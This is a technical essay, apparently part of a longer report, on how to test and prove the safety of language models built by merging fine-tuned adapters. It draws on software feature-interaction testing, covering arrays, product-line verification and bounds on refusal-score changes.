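A configuration is one choice of on or off for every option. A set of configurations has t-wise coverage if every group of t options appears in it with every possible combination of settings. For pairwise coverage, where t is 2, each pair of options must be both on in some configuration, both off in another, and on one at a time in two more. A table of such configurations, with a row for each test and a column for each option, is a covering array. This one covers every pair of four adapters:

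| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

A and B are both off in test 1 and both on in tests 4 and 5. B is on without A in test 2, and A is on without B in test 3. The other five pairs also appear in all four on/off combinations, so five tests cover every pair, whereas testing every configuration would take sixteen.

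The advantage grows with the number of options. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum number of tests for covering pairs, which is the smallest n for which the number of ways to choose n/2 (rounded up) things from n − 1 is at least the number of options. Seven tests can cover up to 15 options, because there are 15 ways to choose four things from six. Eight tests can cover up to 35, so 20 adapters need eight. The covering-array software described in *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) also produces eight tests for 20 options.

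Eight tests are enough. In test 1, every adapter is off. Each adapter is on in exactly four of the other seven tests, and no two adapters have the same four. Two sets of four tests chosen from seven must overlap, so any two adapters are on together at least once. Because their sets are the same size but not identical, each adapter is also on at least once without the other.

### Why eight merges are not enough

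In theory, this greatly reduces the number of tests. By the same formula, 14 configurations would cover all 458,403 pairs of the 958 public adapters that Liu and colleagues collected. But the average merge would contain 516 adapters, excluding the configuration with every adapter off.

Even with 20 adapters, the seven merges contain about 11 adapters each. If the developer averages them, each adapter has about an eleventh of its original strength. In the earlier toy example, the refusal score was 1 − 6ab, where a and b are the two experts' mixing weights, and an equal average of the two failed with a score of −0.5. In an average of eleven adapters, both weights are 1/11, and the score is 0.95 if the other nine adapters have no effect. The test therefore misses the dangerous pair because their weights are too low, even though the merge includes both experts.

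Adding all eleven adapters at full weight avoids the dilution, but the model may then break down regardless of which adapters it contains. If the task vectors are equally long and at right angles, their sum is 3.3 times as long as any one of them. In the merges by Aharon and colleagues, four adapters at full weight were enough to lower the score on school mathematics by ten percentage points. If the merged model failed the test, any of the 55 pairs or any larger group could be responsible. A pass could also be misleading, because a protective adapter might hide an interaction between two others.

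Software options are easier to test this way because they don't weaken each other just by being on at the same time. Call forwarding, for example, works equally well however many other features a subscriber has. Ordinary programs also tend to produce error messages, which help an engineer trace a failure to the options responsible.

A developer could limit each test to the number of adapters that the finished product will contain. If that number is four, each of the 20 adapters is combined with three of its 19 possible partners in each merge, so it has to appear in at least seven merges. Covering all 190 pairs therefore takes at least 35 merges. This is a reasonable design for someone who intends to release merges of four, but it dilutes each pair more than merging the two adapters alone would. The only reliable way to test the pairs is to merge and test each of the 190 separately.

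### How many conditions a real fault needs

Testing only pairs makes sense if most faults need no more than two conditions to occur together. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions needed to trigger known failures. For example, if a microwave's controller fails only when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

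One study compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with the findings of earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Pairwise tests were less effective on a NASA spacecraft's planning software, where they found over 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces.

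Kuhn and colleagues suggest covering all combinations of four to six values when software must be very dependable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, still gives this advice in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* and calls such testing "effectively exhaustive". An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, reports that failures involved a maximum of four to six conditions across six studies, but calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

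The studies, however, count only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and those that need eight conditions are probably the hardest to notice and explain. Of the 342 medical device recalls, 233 had too little information to count. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to software whose inputs take a few separate values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Merged models don't fit either limit, because mixing weights can take any value and a long conversation is a complex sequence of events.

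The counts of conditions in these studies also aren't directly comparable with numbers of experts. A condition can be an input value, so a fault that needs two conditions may involve only one component. For example, a merged model might give a harmful answer only when it includes expert A and expert B, the mixing weight is above 0.4 and the question is about chemistry. That fault needs four conditions but involves only two experts.

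Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, counted features instead. They separated interactions that are visible from outside, such as a crash or a loss of speed, from internal ones, such as code that runs only when certain features are present together. They looked for a different kind in each of four programs:

| Program | Kind of interaction | Visibility |
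|---|---|---|
| Linux, an operating-system kernel | Nested blocks of optional code | Internal |
| BusyBox, a set of Unix tools | Paths of execution between functions | Internal |
| GCC, a compiler | Faults that need certain options | External |
| Apache, a web server | Changes in speed | External |

All four programs had interactions among three or more features. Most involved ten or fewer, but one in Linux involved 34. Internal interactions were far more common than external ones, and external interactions among many features were rare. The researchers called these results preliminary and did not mean them to be generalised, but thought the results cast doubt on the common practice of checking only pairs of features.

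External interactions matter most for safety, so their rarity among large groups of features is mildly encouraging. But this part of the evidence comes from only two programs and covers just nine features in Apache. Kim and Wang's argument that pairs and triples dominate when weight updates are small is also encouraging, but it assumes that the score changes smoothly. Testing pairs first is sensible, but finding no problems in them doesn't prove that larger merges are safe.

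### Testing every configuration of one program

Studies of known faults can't show how many faults a sample would miss, because nobody knows the full list. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, avoided this problem by testing all 26,256 configurations of JHipster, a program that generates web applications from the user's choice of database, login system and other components. Building the test system took eight person-months. Running it took 80 machines four nights, or 4,376 hours of processor time.

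Of the configurations, 35.7% failed to compile or build. Six interaction faults caused nearly all these failures; five were triggered by combining two features and one by combining four. Combining the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool caused 37% of the failures because a single dependency was missing.

With the full list of faults, the researchers could work out how many of the six each sampling method would have found. The figures for random samples are averages over 100 draws.

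| Configurations tested | How chosen | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The developers' own selection | 0 |
| 12 | At random | 2.70 |
| 41 | To cover all pairs | 5 |
| 41 | At random | 4.49 |
| 126 | To cover all triples | 6 |
| 126 | At random | 5.28 |
| 374 | To cover all groups of four | 6 |
| 374 | At random | 5.58 |

The JHipster team chose its 12 configurations from the most popular options and tested them after every change to the code. These tests found no faults, while testing 12 random configurations would have found nearly three on average. Someone who tests only the most popular pairs of adapters could likewise miss unsafe pairs.

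Covering all the triples also exposed the fault that depended on four features. This was partly luck, because tests that cover every triple also cover some groups of four, but not necessarily any particular one. The fault occurred only when one feature, the search engine, was off. A merge can similarly fail when a developer leaves out a protective expert, so the "off" settings in a covering array matter.

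Random sampling did almost as well as the covering arrays, but this is unlikely to carry over to pairs of experts. Every JHipster configuration sets every option, so each test covers many pairs, and even the rarest of the six faults affected 128 configurations. Testing a merge of two experts covers only that pair. If exactly one of 190 pairs is dangerous, a random sample of 41 has a 22% chance of including it.

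The same approach has had some success on industrial products. In *A Technique for Agile and Automatic Interaction Testing for Product Lines*, researchers ran a manufacturer's existing tests on a pairwise covering array of its safety devices and found two interaction faults. They also ran more than 400,000 tests on versions of the Eclipse programming tool. They didn't have to write new tests for each combination, and a developer who merges adapters could similarly reuse the tests supplied with each adapter.

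JHipster faults were also easy to recognise, since an application that won't build has failed. The tests exercised only about 45% of the lines of Java code on average, so some configurations that passed may still have had faults. But a merged model always "builds", and only a well-chosen prompt reveals the failures that matter for safety.

### The 1998 detection contest

Telephone researchers had to find interactions in features that ran without crashing, and in 1998 they held a contest to compare their tools. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) explains that entrants had to use automated tools to find interactions between pairs of features, working from the features' written requirements. The organisers published ten features in February and gave entrants five months to analyse them. They then released two more, which entrants had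 about two weeks to check against each other and the original ten. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) reports that six entrants took part.

The winning team combined an executable model of the telephone network with automatic testing. Du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, describes the method:

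1. Translate each feature's diagram into a small program that reacts to events such as dialling or hanging up.
2. Combine one or two features with the basic telephone service, in a simulated network with four users.
3. Write five to ten properties that the features should satisfy.
4. Generate long random sequences of user actions, leaving out impossible ones such as hanging up twice in a row, and report any sequence that violates a property.

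The team tested 78 configurations this way, with around a million test cases each. Their tool, Lutess, found 83 interactions. The organisers judged 14 of its findings invalid, and it missed 19 interactions on the organisers' list.

Du Bousquet traced most of these errors to the properties rather than the amount of testing. With most features, hanging up ends the call, but with call waiting it may not. The written descriptions didn't spell out how a call ends, so nobody on the team wrote a property about it, and no number of random calls could have exposed a violation. Similarly, another million prompts about malware won't reveal that a merged model has started giving dangerous medical advice.

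The way the team combined features also affected what they found. In one version of the model, a feature with priority could suppress another's output. This let call forwarding hide a fault in which the caller's number appeared on the subscriber's phone even though the call had gone elsewhere. The fault appeared when neither feature had priority. The rule for merging experts can matter just as much, so evaluators should test with the merging rule and mixing weights of the model they intend to release.

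The team worried about when to stop testing, because finding no interaction might only mean that the tests had never created the conditions for one, so they counted how often each feature became active during a test. An evaluator of a merged model could similarly check that, for each expert, the prompts include some on which it behaves differently from the base model. If a chemistry expert and the base model give equivalent replies to every prompt, the test has hardly exercised that expert.

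The organisers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest, held in 2000, encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well. According to the contest's announcement, an entry's score depended on how many features its tool could describe and how many valid interactions it found. Neither criterion penalises false alarms, which is sensible when missing an interaction is worse than making an extra check.

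### Measuring an interaction between two experts

When a merge is harmful, the interaction contrast helps show whether the harm came from one expert or from the combination. Apel and colleagues make a similar comparison for a program's speed, and it works even when nobody has specified how fast the program should be.

For a merge with harmful-response rate h, the contrast is

h(AB) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

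where AB is the merged model, and A and B are the experts applied alone at the mixing weights they have in the merge.

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to each of the four models and gets harmful replies to 5 from the base model, 10 from A, 15 from B and 60 from the merge. A alone adds 0.5 percentage points to the base rate and B adds 1.0, so without an interaction the merge should have a rate of 2.0%. Its actual rate is 6.0%, so the contrast is 6.0 − 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.0 points. If we treat the four sets of replies as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2.2 to 5.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

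The contrast also cancels judging errors that raise all four models' rates equally, for example by 0.5 points each. Some error remains if the judge mislabels more of the merged model's replies because of their unusual style.

However, a contrast in rates doesn't identify the mechanism. In the earlier example of additive erosion, only the merge had a refusal score below zero, and the contrast in scores was zero. Suppose every prompt has these scores and a model gives a harmful answer whenever its score is below zero. The harmful-response rates are then 0% for the base model and both experts and 100% for the merge, so the contrast in rates is 100 percentage points even though the losses in refusal score were additive.

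A merge can be unsafe even when the contrast is zero, because two small increases in the rate can add up to more than the limit allows. Developers should use the limit to decide whether to release the model, and can use the contrast to help explain a failure.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Safety tests often have a few hundred prompts, which is too few to compare low failure rates reliably. Suppose an expert gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and a merge gives them to 3%. The usual approximation for the number of independent prompts per model is

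n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z₁ depends on how often the evaluator will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

Testing 190 pairs at this standard would produce nine or ten false alarms even if no merge differed from its parent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 190, which raises z₁ to about 3.65 and the number of prompts to about 2,000 per model. Higher power costs more again. These are the approximate numbers of prompts per model:

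| Comparison | One pair | Corrected for 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 3%, 80% power | 765 | 1,970 |
| 1% against 3%, 95% power | 1,270 | 2,730 |
| Contrast of 2 points, 80% power | 1,150 | 2,960 |

The contrast needs more prompts because it combines four measured rates instead of two, and each has its own sampling error. The last row assumes rates of 1% for the base model and both experts, and 3% for the merge. If the merge's rate were 2%, the contrast would be one percentage point, and detecting it for a single pair would take about 3,870 prompts per model.

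Testing all 190 merged pairs is feasible. If the mixing weights stay the same, an evaluator needs to test the base model and the 20 single adapters only once, for a total of 211 models. At 2,960 prompts each, they would produce about 625,000 replies. The evaluator could reduce this number by testing every merge without the correction, then retesting the suspicious ones with new prompts. But at 80% power, a test misses one in five merges whose true rate is 3%, so the first round should probably use at least 1,270 prompts per model. The evaluator could use a filter to choose which pairs to test first.

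Evaluators can save some effort by giving every model the same prompts and comparing the replies prompt by prompt, because some requests are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer from any model. Two thousand variations on 50 requests give much less information than 2,000 different requests, so rewording a few requests many times doesn't save effort.

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to show that a merge's rate of harmful replies is below a limit. If 299 randomly chosen prompts draw no harmful replies, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Making that claim about all 190 merges together takes about 820 prompts per merge, again with no harmful replies. Showing that a single merge's rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

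### When the user chooses the combination

A developer who releases only one merged model can test that exact model, so the number of possible merges hardly matters. Testing it with several thousand prompts gives much better evidence than any number of tests on its parent models. The result still depends on the prompts and the judge, but not on an assumption about how the experts combine.

The number of possible combinations matters again when users choose their own adapters from a public hub, or when a service lets each customer combine several. Nobody can test those merges in advance, and tests of similar merges are weak evidence of their safety. Kuhn and colleagues handle continuous inputs by dividing them into ranges and testing one value from each, assuming the rest of the range behaves the same way. That assumption fails when refusal rates hold steady and then drop sharply within a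 range. A developer could test mixing weights of 0.5 and 0.75 and still not know how the model behaves at 0.8.

Someone offering such a service could limit users to combinations that have passed, or test each new one when a customer first asks for it. Otherwise they need an argument that covers merges nobody has tested. Du Bousquet's team looked for such an argument by running a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, on 12 of their telephone pairs. It ran out of time or memory on four. Where it finished without finding a violation, it proved that the property always held in the model, which Lutess could not do even with a million test cases.

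## Proving a combination safe from its parts

A model checker can prove that a pair of telephone features never violates a property, but a company with hundreds of features would need a separate proof for every combination it sells. Makers of software product lines have the same problem. A product line is a family of related programs, each with a different selection from a common set of features. Thüm, Apel and colleagues point out in *A Classification and Survey of Analysis Strategies for Software Product Lines* that 33 independent optional features can make more programs than there are people on Earth. Checking them one at a time, at a second each, would take more than 272 years. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs that cover many programs at once, and for ways to infer that a program is correct from proofs about its features.

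### Three strategies

Thüm and colleagues use the example of a small program that stores objects. The store can hold either one object or many, and an optional access-control feature lets its owner seal it so that nobody can read the contents. Access control adds a check to the ordinary "read" command but not to "read all", a command that only the many-object version has. So in one of the four possible programs, the one that combines access control with many objects, anyone can read everything in a sealed store.

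The simplest strategy is to build all four programs and check each one with existing tools. This finds every fault those tools can detect, but the number of programs can double with each new feature.

A whole-family check instead analyses the code of all the features at once, along with the rules about which features can be combined. It saves time because it doesn't analyse shared code again for every program. However, the engineers need to know all the features in advance, and changing one feature usually means repeating the whole analysis.

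In a feature-by-feature check, engineers examine each feature alone and combine the results. Twenty features need only twenty checks, and nobody has to know what other features exist. But this strategy can't find the fault in the sealed store, since access control and the "read all" command each work correctly alone. According to Thüm and colleagues, the results are complete only for compositional properties, those that interactions between features can't invalidate. They found few methods that rely on this strategy alone; one example is checking the syntax of each feature's code. Most add a second stage to check how the features fit together. The first stage can still save work; for one family of 12 programs, it cut the number of proof commands people had to write by 88%.

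Developers who test each expert for safety and then merge them without further tests skip the second stage of the feature-by-feature strategy. This is valid only if safety is a compositional property of merges. The shortcut is understandable, because a whole-family check of a public hub would be out of date as soon as someone uploaded another adapter.

### The encrypted message

*Fundamental Nonmodularity in Electronic Mail* (Hall, 2005) describes an email system with ten features and 27 interactions that has become a common test case for these methods. *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email* (Calder and Miller, 2003) also bases a model on Hall's design. In the best-known interaction, Bob's program decrypts a message from Alice and then forwards it to Dan in plain text, because the encryption feature encrypts outgoing mail only if it has the recipient's key.

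Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011), in *Feature-Aware Verification*, wrote a version of the email client in C and turned the rule that mail arriving encrypted must leave encrypted into an automatic check. The program records whether each message was encrypted on arrival and reports an error if the message breaks the rule on leaving. A model checker then searches for any sequence of steps that leads to the error.

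The researchers first checked each of the client's 40 valid versions separately. Then they put all the features into one program, which they called a product simulator, with a true-or-false variable for each feature. Wherever a feature changes a function, an "if" statement runs the changed function when that feature's variable is true and the original when it is false. The model checker covers every valid setting of the variables, so a single run checks all 40 versions. The researchers also proved that the simulator has exactly the same interactions as the separate programs, provided those programs contain no type errors.

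Both methods found all nine of Hall's interactions that the researchers had included, and one that Hall hadn't documented, in which Bob's program forwards a message that the new recipient can't decrypt. *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services* (Calder, 1998) had found little evidence that formal methods uncover unknown interactions. The new interaction is some evidence that they do, but it is only one, in a small program that the researchers had written themselves.

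The simulator was about ten times faster than separate checks at proving that an interaction was absent, but 10 to 100 times slower at finding one that was present. Separate checks can stop at the first faulty program, and some interactions occur in all 40 versions, so the first check finds them. Proving that an interaction never occurs requires visiting every reachable state, and the simulator saves a lot of time by visiting shared states only once. A developer who suspects that some merges are unsafe should therefore start by testing merges, since proof becomes more useful when the tests stop finding failures.

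### Featured transition systems

A whole-family check can start from a transition system instead of program code. A transition system is a diagram of a system's possible states, with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to the next. In *Model Checking Lots of Systems*, Classen, Heymans and colleagues (2010) labelled each arrow with the feature that provides it, so that one diagram could describe a whole family. They called this a featured transition system.

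Their example is a vending machine that sells soda, tea or both. It may also let customers cancel a purchase, and it may give drinks away. These options make 12 possible machines. The basic machine has a "pay" arrow, and the free-drinks feature adds a "free" arrow that takes priority over it. A model checker follows the arrows and records which machines can reach each state. All 12 can be in the starting state, but only the six without free drinks can take the "pay" arrow, so the checker records those six for the state it leads to. If the checker reaches a forbidden state, the record shows which machines can reach it.

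A checker that ignored the labels could raise false alarms. For example, it might find a sequence in which one customer pays and the next gets a free drink, although none of the 12 machines does this. Classen and colleagues tried their method on 64 versions of a controller for a mine's water pump. It was 3.5 times faster on average than checking the versions separately, and seven times faster at best.

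In 2013, Apel, von Rhein and colleagues, in *Strategies for Product-Line Verification*, compared whole-family checks with sampling on six product lines, three of which they had written in both C and Java. This table shows the average time saved compared with checking every program:

| What they checked | Time saved | Covers every program? |
|---|---|---|
| A sample that includes every feature | 75% | No |
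| A sample that includes every pair of features | 60% | No |
| A sample that includes every triple | 36% | No |
| The whole family at once | 73% | Yes |

The whole-family check saved nearly as much time as the smallest sample and missed nothing that separate checks would have found. Apel and colleagues traced the savings to steps that the programs share. The checker goes through shared steps once and splits its search only where a feature makes a difference. It rejoins branches that differ only in which features are on. The time saved correlated with the number of steps saved (0.84).

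The comparison left out feature-by-feature checking for lack of practical tools and case studies. So even for ordinary software in 2013, there was little practical experience with the strategy most like testing experts separately.

### Feature interfaces

One way to make feature-by-feature checks work is to record what each feature needs from the others. Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, in *Interfaces for Modular Feature Verification*, describe a method with two steps:

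1. **Verification.** A model checker proves a property of one feature. While doing so, it works out what has to be true at the points where another feature could take over or return control. It stores these conditions in the feature's interface.
2. **Preservation.** When someone adds a second feature, the checker examines only the new feature and tests whether it keeps the stored conditions true.

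The software generates the interfaces automatically because, in the researchers' experience, programmers rarely write detailed specifications. An interface lists the conditions and the states where control can leave or return. It also separates facts about a message from choices made inside a feature.

Forwarding complicates the preservation step because the forwarding code doesn't mention encryption, so the checker can't assume either that a message is encrypted or that it isn't. It checks the property twice, first with all such unknown facts set to true (the optimistic check) and then with all of them set to false (the pessimistic check). If the property fails the optimistic check, it is definitely false, and if it passes the pessimistic check, it is definitely true. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", and someone has to check the combined features.

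A new feature can also change what a property means. In the companion paper, Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2002), in *Verifying Cross-Cutting Features as Open Systems*, give the example of a remailer that hides a sender's identity. At first, a message counts as anonymous once the remailer has removed the sender's name. If someone adds digital signatures, the signature can reveal the sender, so an anonymous message must also be unsigned. The method prepares for such changes by checking stricter and looser versions of terms that might change. (Call forwarding changes the meaning of "the called user" in much the same way.)

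Li and colleagues reproduced all ten of the Hall interactions they tried. Their earlier method, which couldn't handle unknown facts or changing terms, found only three. The models were too small to give useful timings. In their version of the email system, the secret message leaks only when encryption, decryption and forwarding are all present, because without decryption the forwarded message stays encrypted. Checking encryption with each of the other two features separately would have missed the leak.

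### The assume-guarantee rule

Feature interfaces are an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "component M guarantees G, provided that everything around it satisfies A". The basic rule for two components is:

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then M₁ ⊕ M₂ ⊨ G

Here "true" means that M₂ needs no assumption at all. Engineers can check the two conditions separately and never have to analyse the combination.

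In the email example, let M₁ be the basic program with encryption and M₂ the forwarding feature. The guarantee G is that no message that arrived encrypted leaves in plain text. Encryption can guarantee this under the assumption A that no other feature sends a decrypted message to someone whose key is missing. But forwarding sends messages to Dan whether or not the program has his key, so it doesn't satisfy A and the proof fails. The developer can tell from the failed condition that forwarding must hold back decrypted messages when there is no key. With that change, forwarding satisfies A, and the rule proves that the combination satisfies G.

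The savings grow with the number of features. With 20 other optional features, an engineer could make 20 checks, one for each feature against A, instead of checking more than a million combinations. This works because A restricts what each feature does by itself.

Circular reasoning can make such a proof invalid. Suppose encryption guarantees G only if forwarding satisfies A, and forwarding satisfies A only if encryption guarantees G. Both statements can be true of a program that violates A and G. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by reasoning one step at a time. If each feature behaves correctly at the next step whenever the other has behaved correctly so far, then neither can be the first to fail.

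An ordinary safety test of an expert also gives a guarantee under the assumption that the expert's task vector is the only change to the base model. Adding a second expert always breaks that assumption. Reasoning one step at a time doesn't help, because both task vectors affect the same calculation at the same time.

A more useful guarantee would allow for other experts. For example, a developer might guarantee that an expert still refuses 99% of a set of harmful requests after someone adds any other update up to a certain length. A merge could meet that length limit. But the guarantee covers infinitely many possible updates, so no number of tests could prove it.

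### Which properties compose

Some properties of a merge follow from its parts. If neither adapter changes a model's first ten layers, their merge doesn't either. If two updates have lengths r₁ and r₂, their sum is no longer than r₁ + r₂, and their average is no longer than the longer of the two. These proofs are simple and can prevent mistakes. They also fit Calder's advice to apply formal methods to small, crucial problems where the benefit justifies the effort. However, the proofs only cover the model's weights, not what it writes.

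Information-flow properties are a well-studied example in computer security of properties that may not compose. They limit what people without clearance can infer about secret data from the outputs they can see. Suppose the secret is a single bit, m, and k is a random bit. One component publishes 1 if m and k differ and 0 if they are the same. Another publishes k. The first output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever m is, and the second does not depend on m, so neither reveals anything about m on its own. But anyone who sees both can work out m. For instance, if the outputs are 1 and 0, then k is 0 and m differs from it, so m is 1.

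Under several formal definitions of secrecy, connecting systems that are each secure can produce a system that is not. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a definition that avoids this problem, called restrictiveness. A system built by connecting restrictive systems is also restrictive.

How systems are connected also matters. Non-interference requires that secret activity have no effect on what people without clearance can see. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems preserves non-interference if there is no feedback, that is, if no system's output can return to influence its own input. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves non-interference when there is feedback. Mantel (2002) showed that a combination can even gain a security property.

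Whether merging safe experts produces a safe model depends on the merging rule. If every expert has a passing refusal score, averaging their weights is guaranteed to preserve the pass only if the score is linear in the weights. Adding their task vectors may produce a model that fails even if the score is linear.

Restrictiveness suggests another approach, which is to require each part to have a property that is preserved when the parts are combined. Suppose a developer could prove that every model in some region of weight space is safe, and that the straight line between any two models in the region stays inside it. Any average of experts from that region would then be safe, however curved the score was. Requiring experts to come from the region might rule out many harmless ones outside it. The hard part would be proving that every model inside it is safe.

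### What merged weights lack

Methods for product lines rely on things that ordinary programs have and merged models mostly lack, such as a clear interface. The email features meet at named functions for incoming and outgoing mail. The method in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994) needs even more detail to detect telephone interactions automatically. Its tables, like Au and Atlee's, describe each feature state by state, and they include assertions such as a claim on a shared device. One row for call waiting specifies that when a user switches calls during an active call, the feature puts that call on hold and enters the "held call" state. An adapter file contains no comparable description from which a program could derive the conditions that another adapter must preserve.

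A model checker also needs a set of states that it can search completely. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, too many to check individually. Model checkers handle large programs by treating many similar states as one. Prompts are much harder to group safely, because changing a single word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

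The property should also be true or false of each run of the program. "An encrypted message never leaves in plain text" qualifies, since one bad run violates it. A 99% refusal rate does not, because it can only be measured over many replies. Secrecy doesn't either, because checking it means comparing the outputs for different secrets. Instead of a refusal rate, a developer could require that the model never give a harmful answer to a particular prompt, but a proof would then need an exact definition of "harmful". If another model judges the replies, the proof shows only that this judge would approve them.

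A product simulator for merges would be easy to build. Each layer could use the weights

W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + …

with the mixing weights as variables. The trouble is that whole-family checks save time on steps that the programs share. An email program does many things in exactly the same way whether or not forwarding is on. Two different merges usually have different activations from the first adapted layer onwards, and these are unlikely to become identical again. The search would therefore split early and hardly ever rejoin.

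A checker could instead calculate a range of possible values that covers many merges together. This works well for a single network unit. In the earlier example, a unit's input is −1 in the base model and each of two experts raises it by 0.6, so with mixing weights a and b the input is

z = −1 + 0.6a + 0.6b

The unit is active only if z is above 0. In any average of the two experts, a + b = 1 and z is −0.4, which proves that the unit stays inactive. If a and b can each take any value from 0 to 1, z can reach 0.2 and the proof fails.

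In a full network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next and tend to widen. A careless calculation would also let an adapter's mixing weight be 1 in one layer and 0 in the next, even though it must be the same in both. This would produce false alarms about merges that nobody could make.

### Limiting how far the score can move

The closest substitute for a proof about features is probably a bound based on the size of the updates. Let s again be the refusal score for one prompt, which must stay above 0. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance of 1 can never change s by more than L. Then, for non-negative mixing weights,

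s(merge) ≥ s(base) − L × (λ₁‖τ₁‖ + λ₂‖τ₂‖ + …)

If the base model scores 1, L is 0.3 and every task vector has length 1, adding three experts at full weight leaves a score of at least 0.1, so the merge is safe on this prompt whatever the directions of the task vectors. With four experts the bound falls to −0.2, which doesn't show whether the merge is safe, because the true score could still be well above zero. Averaging such experts, however many there are, gives a score of at least 0.7.

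This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning in which each developer guarantees only the length of an update. Anyone can check that length from the weights, without running the expert. The difficulty is finding a value of L that is correct and small enough to be useful.

For a simple network, one can calculate a bound directly. Suppose there are k layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and replaces negative results with 0. Let w be the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input, and let d be the largest factor by which the update to any layer can. If the network's input has length 1, the update can change the output by at most

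(w + d)ᵏ − wᵏ

Each layer can stretch the existing difference between the merged and base models by a factor of up to w, and the layer's update adds a new difference of up to d times the length of the merged model's activations. Adding these up over all the layers gives the formula.

The next table applies it to 32 layers. Each expert's update has a stretch factor 1% as large as the layer's own, and the merge adds the experts at full weight.

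| Stretch per layer, w | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| 1.1 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 33.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 billion | 3.8 billion | 6.8 billion |

If the base model's score is 1 and the score can't change by more than the output does, the proof works for at most two experts when w = 1. When w = 1.1, the bound is too loose to prove even one expert safe, although a test might show that this expert's score had hardly changed. The proof would then require the update's stretch factor to be below about 0.14% of the layer's, instead of 1%. When w = 2, the limit falls to about seven parts in a trillion.

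These numbers are only an illustration, because language models also contain attention and normalisation layers, which need their own bounds. But any method that multiplies worst cases layer by layer will have a similar problem in a deep network. The calculation assumes that, at every layer, the input points in the direction the layer stretches most and the update does as much damage as possible. A more careful method could get a tighter bound by following the actual activations for one prompt, but that bound would apply only to that prompt.

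Better mathematics can't remove all of this looseness, because a bound that uses only the length of an update has to hold for the most harmful update of that length. In the Qwen model that Chen and colleagues studied, even a very short move in the worst direction was ruinous. Such a bound couldn't prove that model safe beyond this distance, and ordinary fine-tuning probably moves the weights farther.

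### Using the test results as well

A tighter bound could start from tests of the two experts. Ji and colleagues' limit on the interaction contrast, K times the product of the updates' lengths, also holds for a smooth refusal score whose curvature never exceeds K. If u and v are the two updates at the mixing weights used in the merge, then

s(merge) ≥ s(A) + s(B) − s(base) − K‖u‖‖v‖

where A and B are the experts tested alone at those weights. Suppose the base model scores 1, the experts score 0.8 and 0.7, and both updates have length 1. Without an interaction, the merge would score 0.5. If K is 0.2, the interaction can't lower this by more than 0.2, so the merge scores at least 0.3 and passes. If K is 2, the bound is −1.5 and proves nothing.

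Smaller mixing weights help more here than in the bound based on length alone. At half weight each update has length 0.5, so with K = 2 the largest possible interaction falls from 2 to 0.5. If tests at half weight gave scores of 0.9 and 0.85, the merge would score at least 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the developer could approve it without testing it on this prompt.

For larger merges, the bound adds up K times the product of the two update lengths for every pair of experts. It needs no extra term for triples, provided K limits the curvature everywhere the merge could go. Ten experts with updates of length 1 form 45 pairs, so adding the updates at full weight gives a bound of 45K on their interaction. Averaging them reduces the bound to 0.45K, because each update is then a tenth as long.

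In the earlier toy example with a score of 1 − 6ab, K is 6 if the two task vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The bound is then exact, because these two experts interact as strongly as the curvature allows. Most pairs probably interact much less. If another pair's score were 1 − 0.06ab in a network where K is still 6, the full-weight merge would score 0.94, but the bound would prove only that it scores at least −5.

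Applying this bound to a language model requires a reliable value for K, which Ji and colleagues did not have for theirs. Measuring the curvature in a sample of directions would give an estimate, but the sample could miss the worst direction, so the result would not be a proof. A developer could instead measure how strongly the two actual experts interact, which doesn't require knowing the worst case. The direct way to do that is to merge them and test the result.

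## Preventing and resolving interactions

When a merge fails its safety test, the developer still has to fix it. If users can combine adapters freely, most of their merges will never be tested. Telephone engineers had both problems, and some looked for designs that would prevent or resolve whole classes of interactions without anyone having to predict each one.

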